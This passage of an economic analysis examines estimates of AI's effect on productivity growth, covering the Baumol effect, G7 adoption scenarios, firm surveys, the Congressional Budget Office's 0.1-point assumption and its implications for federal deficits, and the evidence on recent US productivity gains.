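If the elasticity is below 1, accounting's share shrinks and the Baumol effect reduces the total gain. The opposite happens if the elasticity is above 1.

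The table also shows why the Baumol effect is strongest in the OECD scenarios where workers cannot change sector. When accountants have to stay in accounting, they produce more of a service that people already have enough of, so its price has to fall even further. Letting them move uses AI's gain in accounting to provide more nursing. The Baumol effect is often described as workers moving into sectors where productivity is stagnant, and a common way of splitting up productivity growth counts that movement as a loss. Filippucci and colleagues point out that this method leaves out prices.

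US computer and electronics manufacturing is a real example. Its TFP rose by around 800 percent between 1995 and 2007, according to the presentation of *Miracle or Myth?*, but buyers spent a smaller part of their money on its products, and its share of the economy fell from 2.2 to 1.7 percent.

In Penn Wharton's projection, the exposed sectors instead grow as a share of the economy, which adds just under 0.04 points a year to total growth. Falling prices alone would have this effect only if the elasticity were above 1, as in the last row of the table, and the history of computer manufacturing suggests that they would not be enough. The exposed sectors could also grow for other reasons, for example if people spend more of their income on software and finance as they become richer, a trend that the accountants and nurses example does not include.

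Over the next ten years, this disagreement matters much less than the treatment of labor's share, which roughly doubles the low estimate. Penn Wharton's boost adds only about 0.4 percent to productivity in a decade. In the OECD model, Filippucci and colleagues find that the Baumol effect stays small if buyers are flexible enough about what they buy or if workers and capital can move freely.

### Differences within the G7

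In the G7 paper's slow scenario, AI spreads at the pace electricity did and adds 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points a year to labor productivity growth, depending on the country. In the medium scenario, it spreads at the pace of computers and the internet and adds 0.5 to 1 point. In the fast scenario, it spreads at the pace of mobile phones and adds 0.8 to 1.3 points. The medium and fast scenarios also count tasks that AI can do only with added software.

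| Country | Share of GDP in the five most exposed sectors | Firms using AI in core functions by 2034 (range for the country's group) | Extra labor productivity growth, points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | about 25% | 30 to 60% | 0.4 to 1.3 |
| United Kingdom | about 23% | 30 to 60% | 0.4 to 1.3 |
| Canada | between 15 and 25% | 30 to 60% | in between |
| Germany | about 15% | 30 to 60% | in between |
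| France | between 15 and 25% | 15 to 50% | in between |
| Italy | about 15% | 15 to 50% | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| Japan | about 15% | 15 to 50% | 0.2 to 0.8 |

The five sectors are IT services, telecoms, publishing and media, finance, and professional services such as law and engineering. Italy's estimate is lower than the United States' because Italy has less of this work and lower assumed adoption.

A rough calculation can separate the effects of industry mix and adoption. Suppose that 80 percent of tasks are exposed in the five sectors and 40 percent in the rest of the economy. Average exposure is then 50 percent in the United States and 46 percent in a country where the five sectors make up 15 percent of GDP, which lowers the gain by only about 8 percent. Cutting adoption from 60 to 50 percent, as in the fast scenario, lowers the gain by 17 percent. Cutting adoption from 30 to 15 percent, as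 in the slow scenario, halves the gain.

Adoption therefore explains nearly all of the gap in the slow scenario. In the fast scenario, the two factors together lower the gain by about 23 percent, while the published estimates for Italy and Japan are almost 40 percent below the American one. Differences between individual industries, which this calculation ignores, may account for some of the rest. Germany's industry mix resembles Italy's, but Germany is in the group with higher assumed adoption, which helps explain why its estimate is higher.

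The assumed differences in adoption matter so much because the economists put every country on the same S-shaped curve, but at different points. A country that starts a few years behind can have half the leader's adoption rate while the curve is steep, then catch up as the leader approaches its limit. Much of the gap between countries may therefore be temporary.

The starting adoption rates are also uncertain. Official surveys in different countries ask about different uses of AI, periods and sizes of firm. For the United Kingdom and Japan, Filippucci and colleagues had no comparable figure and estimated one from each country's digital infrastructure, skills and industry mix. Industry mix therefore affects the results for these two countries through both exposure and adoption.

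### Are firms adopting AI as quickly as assumed?

In both papers, adoption means regular use of AI in a firm's core business, so an employee who occasionally drafts an email with a chatbot doesn't count. When the 2024 paper came out, official surveys put adoption at 5 to 15 percent in most countries.

The US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026) reports that 3.7 percent said yes in September 2023 and about 10 percent in late 2025. If the share kept rising by the same number of points each year, it would reach about 36 percent in 2034. If it followed an S-shaped curve through these two figures and all firms eventually adopted AI, it would be close to 90 percent. The G7 paper's range of 30 to 60 percent for the United States therefore looks plausible, and perhaps cautious, as a forecast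 of the share of firms that will use AI this way.

Measured AI adoption depends heavily on the survey question. In November 2025 the Census Bureau began asking about AI in any business function, and measured adoption jumped to about 18 percent. Across the OECD, 20 percent of all firms and over 52 percent of large firms used AI in 2025, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Эксперты ОЭСР выявили зависимость внедрения ИИ от размера предприятий* (2026). Large firms produce more than small ones, so the share of output from firms that use AI is probably higher than the share of firms that use it. Counting workers instead of firms gives another figure. In a European Central Bank survey, 44 percent of employed people in the euro area used AI at least weekly, but only about 18 percent used it daily, according to Business Quarter's *Euro area workplace AI adoption reaches 44%* (2026).

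Much less evidence supports the assumption that firms with AI use it for all their exposed tasks. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia and found that 69 percent of firms actively used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. If firms use AI for only half of their exposed tasks, the OECD's formula gives half the gain at any adoption rate.

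Nine in ten of the executives also reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity over the past three years. This does not rule out the OECD's assumptions, because the narrow Census figure could be consistent with a tenth of firms using AI intensively. But if AI raises productivity by 30 percent on 36 percent of the work, each of those firms should already be about 11 percent more productive.

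In 2026, the OECD surveyed more than 8,000 employers and 22,000 workers in 13 countries. The first results, published on December 1 in the OECD's *The employment impact of AI*, are about jobs, so they test the adoption assumption only indirectly. Over the past year, 11 percent of employers with AI cut staff, almost the same as the 12 percent among other employers, and 39 percent of employers with AI added staff, according to Kommersant's *ИИ редко приводит к увольнениям* (2026). Seventy-one percent of employers with AI expected it to have no effect on the size of their workforce over the next year. Firms can become more productive without cutting jobs if they sell more, so these answers don't contradict the OECD's projections, but they do suggest that few employers have yet used AI to do the same work with far fewer people.

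The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expect AI to have a larger effect over the next three years, raising their firms' productivity by 1.4 percent on average, with 0.8 percent more output and 0.7 percent fewer employees. That productivity gain is nearly 0.5 percentage points a year, close to the bottom of the G7 paper's range for the United States and the United Kingdom.

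## What does the Congressional Budget Office assume, and does the evidence support it?

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) published its first report on AI in December 2024, at the request of the House Budget Committee. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential Effects on the Economy and the Federal Budget* (CBO 2024) describes in qualitative terms how AI could affect output, jobs, wages and the budget, and gives no estimate of growth. It treats the direction, size and timing of the budget effects as uncertain.

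Some of these effects come through the wider economy. If firms produce more with AI, incomes and profits rise, and tax revenue rises with them. AI could raise or lower employment, according to BABL AI's *AI Adoption May Reshape U.S. Economy and Federal Budget, CBO Report Finds*. It could also widen or narrow wage gaps. In passages quoted by the House Budget Committee (2024), CBO notes that generative AI can help low-skilled workers within an occupation, whereas earlier forms of AI raised the pay of some skilled workers.

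Other effects come from the government's own use of AI. The Internal Revenue Service could audit more effectively, and Medicare, Medicaid and Social Security could lose less money to fraud. But agencies might also spend more to use the technology.

CBO's report cites research by Acemoglu and the labor economist David Autor (MIT, *CBO Report*, 2024). But because CBO made no forecast, it did not need to convert any measure of exposure into a share of GDP.

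### The 0.1-point assumption

A little over a year later, in a short forecast published in January, CBO (2026) listed the adoption of generative AI among the forces supporting growth in 2027 and 2028. Its ten-year baseline, published in February, adds 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth in the nonfarm business sector to account for AI, according to Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* CBO projects that by 2036 output will be 1 percent higher than it would be without AI, as Bove (2026) reported in *Trump’s immigration curbs will help take 2.4 million people out of the workforce*.

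The two figures are consistent. Nonfarm business makes up about 75 percent of the economy, so 0.1 points of extra TFP growth there directly adds about 0.75 percent to GDP over ten years. Added investment can account for the rest. Using CBO's own earlier analysis, Dynan and colleagues estimate that 0.5 points of extra TFP growth would raise GDP by about 5 percent after a decade. At that ratio, 0.1 points would raise it by about 1 percent.

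In its summary of the February outlook, CBO attributes faster productivity growth to wider adoption of generative AI. It does not explain, there or in its slides on the economic forecast, where the 0.1 points come from or whether they are based on estimates of exposure to AI. CBO has not published a figure for AI's effect after the first decade. Dynan and colleagues were still using the 0.1 points in July 2026.

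CBO's assumption implies an economy-wide gain in total factor productivity of about 0.75 percent over ten years, close to Acemoglu's estimate of 0.66 percent. CBO's figure is about half the gain Penn Wharton projects and less than a third of the OECD economists' low estimate.

CBO aims for the middle of the range of likely outcomes, and its estimate of 0.1 percentage points looks low by that standard. Acemoglu's similar figure depends on the assumption that computing costs stay constant and on a cost estimate for computer vision. CBO also completed its forecast on December 3, 2025, so the forecast doesn't account for AI progress in 2026.

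A low estimate is still defensible. Dynan and colleagues cite work by Jones showing that output per person has grown at a fairly stable rate for 150 years, even as major new technologies arrived. CBO's starting growth trend already includes the gains from computers and the internet. If AI mostly replaces those older sources of growth as they fade, adding even 0.1 percentage points to the trend would count some growth twice.

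### From productivity to the deficit

The assumption enters the budget through potential GDP, the most the economy could produce if it used labor and capital at their maximum sustainable rates. CBO divides the growth of potential GDP into growth of the labor force and growth of output per member of the labor force. Swagel (2026), in *The Budget and Economic Outlook*, testimony to a Senate subcommittee by CBO's director, gives these averages:

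| Average growth, percent a year | 2008–2025 | 2026–2030 | 2031–2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential labor force | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Potential output per member of the labor force | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Potential GDP | 2.0 | 2.1 | 1.8 |

The Congressional Budget Office projects that growth in output per worker will rise by 0.3 percentage points after 2025, and AI could account for about a third of that increase. It expects labor force growth to slow by the same amount because the population is aging and immigration is falling. Faster productivity growth offsets that slowdown until about 2030, after which total economic growth slows despite AI.

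CBO expects actual GDP growth to average 1.8 percent a year from 2027 to 2036. The Trump administration expects 3.0 percent, according to AEI's *The Congressional Budget Office’s Updated Projections* (2026), which takes the figure from a *Wall Street Journal* column. After ten years, the economy would be about 12 percent larger at the administration's rate than at CBO's.

With CBO's labor force, 3.0 percent growth would require output per worker to rise by about 2.6 percent a year. CBO puts the average at 2.4 percent even for 1950 to 1973, the best period in its comparison. To close the whole gap by itself, AI would need to add about 1.3 points a year to growth instead of 0.1. That matches the top of the OECD economists' range for the United States.

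Faster growth increases taxable income, but it also tends to raise interest rates, which makes federal debt more expensive. CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) projects that rates will stay above their average of the past decade because of faster productivity growth and larger federal debt. By contrast, the administration has used the prospect of large productivity gains from AI to argue for lower rates. The Reuters reporters Lawder and Cowan described CBO's projection of a small boost from AI as a setback for that argument.

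CBO regularly estimates how much its deficit projections would change if the economy did better or worse than expected. A lasting change of 0.1 percentage points in productivity growth would change the total deficit over ten years by roughly $300 billion, according to *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, a July 2026 analysis of CBO's estimates by Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

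A rough calculation gives a figure similar to Penn Wharton's preliminary $400 billion. Suppose AI raises revenue in line with GDP, by almost nothing at first and by 1 percent in 2036, for an average increase of half a percent. CBO projects revenue of $70.2 trillion over the decade, according to American Action Forum's *Highlights of CBO’s February 2026 Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026). Half a percent of that is about $350 billion, before any change in interest costs.

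These sums are small compared with the deficits. In CBO's *How Changes in Economic Conditions Might Affect the Federal Budget* (2026), each of four unfavorable scenarios adds between $166 billion and $379 billion to projected deficits of $24.4 trillion from 2027 to 2036. If AI added nothing to productivity, the total would be a little over 1 percent larger.

### Budget studies that assume faster growth

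Several studies of AI and the federal budget assume that AI speeds up growth by a certain amount, rather than estimating that amount from exposure. They then work out what would happen to deficits and debt.

The Brookings working paper *Can AI Restore Fiscal Sustainability in the US*, from July 2026, assumes a once-in-a-generation productivity boom. In its simplest scenario, the boom lifts the whole economy and cuts the annual deficit by about 5 percentage points of GDP by 2036, to roughly 2 percent. Bove (2026), in *AI’s $2.2 trillion deficit fix is already half fake, economists say*, puts the saving at $2.2 trillion. That figure appears to be for 2036 alone, since it is about 5 percent of the nearly $47 trillion GDP that CBO's projections imply for that year.

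The other scenarios add effects that an ordinary boom might not have. If AI improves medicine, people live longer and draw Social Security and Medicare for more years. If it displaces workers, more of them need income support. Income may move from wages to profits, which the government taxes less heavily. Higher interest rates could raise interest payments on the debt, and an AI arms race could raise defense spending. Together, these effects could cancel more than half of the saving.

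This boom is far larger than anything CBO assumes. If GDP were 1 percent higher in 2036 and federal spending stayed the same in dollars, the deficit would fall by only about a quarter of a percentage point of GDP. The Brookings result is useful for deciding how to prepare for a boom, but it is not evidence that one is coming. The offsetting costs it describes may also apply to CBO's smaller gain, because the $300 billion figure is for faster productivity growth in general and does not account for job losses or longer lives.

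Dynan and colleagues also assume their growth rates, and they decline to assign probabilities to their four scenarios. In the first three, AI adds 0.5 percentage points a year to TFP growth on top of CBO's 0.1. In the fourth, it adds a full point but permanently displaces many workers. The first scenario is the most favorable of the 0.5-point scenarios because everyone's income rises proportionally and nobody loses a job. In that scenario, federal debt after thirty years is 39 percentage points of GDP lower than the 175 percent CBO projects.

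Taxes account for only 2 of the 39 points of that improvement, because revenue rises in dollars but barely rises as a share of GDP. About 30 points come from spending that grows more slowly than the economy. For example, Social Security benefits for people who have already retired rise with prices instead of wages, and CBO's methods hold down some other spending when growth is faster. Another 7 points come from the combined effect of higher GDP and higher interest rates on existing debt.

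Dynan and colleagues doubt that Congress would let spending fall behind economic growth. Defense spending and many domestic programs have shown no trend relative to GDP in recent decades, so lawmakers would probably spend some of the gain. This seems a stronger reason for caution than uncertainty about tax revenue. Even if AI raises growth by exactly the assumed amount, the budget will improve as much as projected only if benefits for retirees and spending on public services grow more slowly than the economy.

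The Budget Lab at Yale put growth predictions from a survey of economists, technologists and others into a simple budget model. In the most optimistic scenario, with strong productivity growth and no mass unemployment, debt stops rising as a share of the economy, according to Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026). The Yale economists do not present this as a forecast, and the result can be no more reliable than the survey predictions.

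### Has AI already raised productivity?

US labor productivity grew about 1.5 percent a year in the 2010s, roughly half its pace in the boom of 1995 to 2004. It then jumped and fell back during the pandemic. Syverson (2026), in *Understanding AI and Productivity*, regards that swing as mostly a measurement effect. When restaurants and hotels send staff home, for instance, average output per hour rises because the people still working are in jobs with higher measured output, even though nobody has become more productive.

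The rise since 2022 has lasted longer. CSIS puts annual growth at 2.4 percent since then, up from 1.3 percent between 2013 and 2019. Optimists see an early gain from AI and other new technologies, but Luck argues that firms are mostly shedding workers they kept on the payroll through 2020 and 2021 while waiting for demand to recover. If a firm needed 90 people but kept 100, it can let ten go and produce just as much. This raises its output per worker by 11 percent, but only once.

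Luck first compares the recent rise in productivity with earlier ones. From 1995 to 2000, output grew by about 5 percent a year, well above its usual 3 percent, and productivity rose with it. Since 2022, output has grown at about its earlier pace while growth in hours has slowed sharply. The recent pattern looks more like the recovery after the 2009 recession, when productivity rose because firms cut labor faster than output fell. The comparison alone can't show whether AI caused the recent rise, because a technology that replaces workers would also let firms produce the same amount in fewer hours.

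Luck also cites a measure of TFP from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that removes the effect of working existing staff and machines harder. This measure grew by 0.07 percent over the year to early 2026, while labor productivity grew by about 2.5 percent. Added capital may explain part of that gap, but TFP growth so close to zero makes a large gain from AI over that period unlikely.

Comparing industries is the most direct test. If AI caused the rise, the industries most exposed to it or using it most should have cut hours or raised productivity the most. Luck tried six measures of industries' exposure to AI, including one based on about two million conversations with Claude. None of them predicted which industries had slower growth in hours after 2022 or faster productivity growth through 2024. A measure of labor hoarding did predict the slowdown in hours, even when Luck included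 each AI measure in the same calculation.

This is good evidence that AI did not cause most of the rise, but weaker evidence that hoarding did, because the reported link is between hoarding and hours rather than hoarding and productivity.

Luck's estimate of the cost to the budget also needs careful reading. Luck calculates that the government could have to borrow about $2.2 trillion more over ten years if the labor-driven part of the rise fully reversed. At $300 billion for each 0.1 percentage points, that corresponds to productivity growth about 0.7 points below the forecast. The Brookings figure is the same only by coincidence, since it covers a single year.

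But CBO does not appear to have built that much of the recent rise into its baseline. Its projected growth in output per worker for 2026 to 2030 is only 0.3 percentage points above the average since 2008. If none of that extra growth occurred for a decade, the cost would be around $900 billion, of which the AI assumption accounts for only about $300 billion. The comparison is rough, since CBO's measure covers the whole economy and is per worker instead of per hour.

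Economists at the Federal Reserve Board reached a similar view in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026). They find that AI's effect on aggregate productivity growth so far appears small, and that the recent pickup probably reflects factors that predate the spread of generative AI. They find large effects on data center investment and on the prices of some data center inputs, such as memory chips, both of which have risen sharply. AI can therefore raise GDP through construction and equipment spending well before it raises productivity across the economy.

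Economists disagree about how much AI has raised productivity so far. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, thinks it may have added about 0.5 percentage points in total since 2019, according to *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (冯, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. That would be about half of what CBO expects by 2036. In the same article, Ilian Mihov of the business school INSEAD attributes none of the growth in 2024 and 2025 to AI and calculates that TFP has since fallen.

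### What the data can test

A forecast of gradual gains implies almost no visible effect by 2026. Penn Wharton expected AI to add just 0.01 points to growth in 2025. According to Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a major new technology usually improves and gets cheaper, then firms invest in it and adopt it widely, and only after that do productivity gains appear in national figures. Furman adds that some firms become less productive at first because they hire people to work out how to use AI before it raises their output.

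The same problem affects Luck's industry test, which stops in 2024. A straight line between the 2023 and 2025 figures on the Census Bureau's narrow measure of adoption gives about 7 percent of firms using AI at the end of 2024. Even in finance, the OECD economists' formula would then predict a total gain of only about 1 percent (0.30 × 0.50 × 0.07). Ordinary differences between industries could easily hide an effect that small, especially so soon after the pandemic.

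The results are therefore evidence against the claim that AI caused most of the rise since 2022, but they barely test CBO's assumed AI boost of 0.1 percentage points. National totals may never test it well. CBO gives a two-thirds chance that growth in GDP, before adjusting for inflation, will average between 2.7 and 5.1 percent a year through 2036. That range is 2.4 percentage points wide, or 24 times the assumed boost.

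Industry and company data are more likely to reveal a small effect, because researchers can use them to compare heavy and light users of AI in the same economy. Luck supports a bipartisan Senate bill, the AI DATA Act, that would expand federal data collection on AI. Even without the bill, industry figures for 2025 and 2026 should provide a fairer test than those for 2024, because many more firms were using AI by then.
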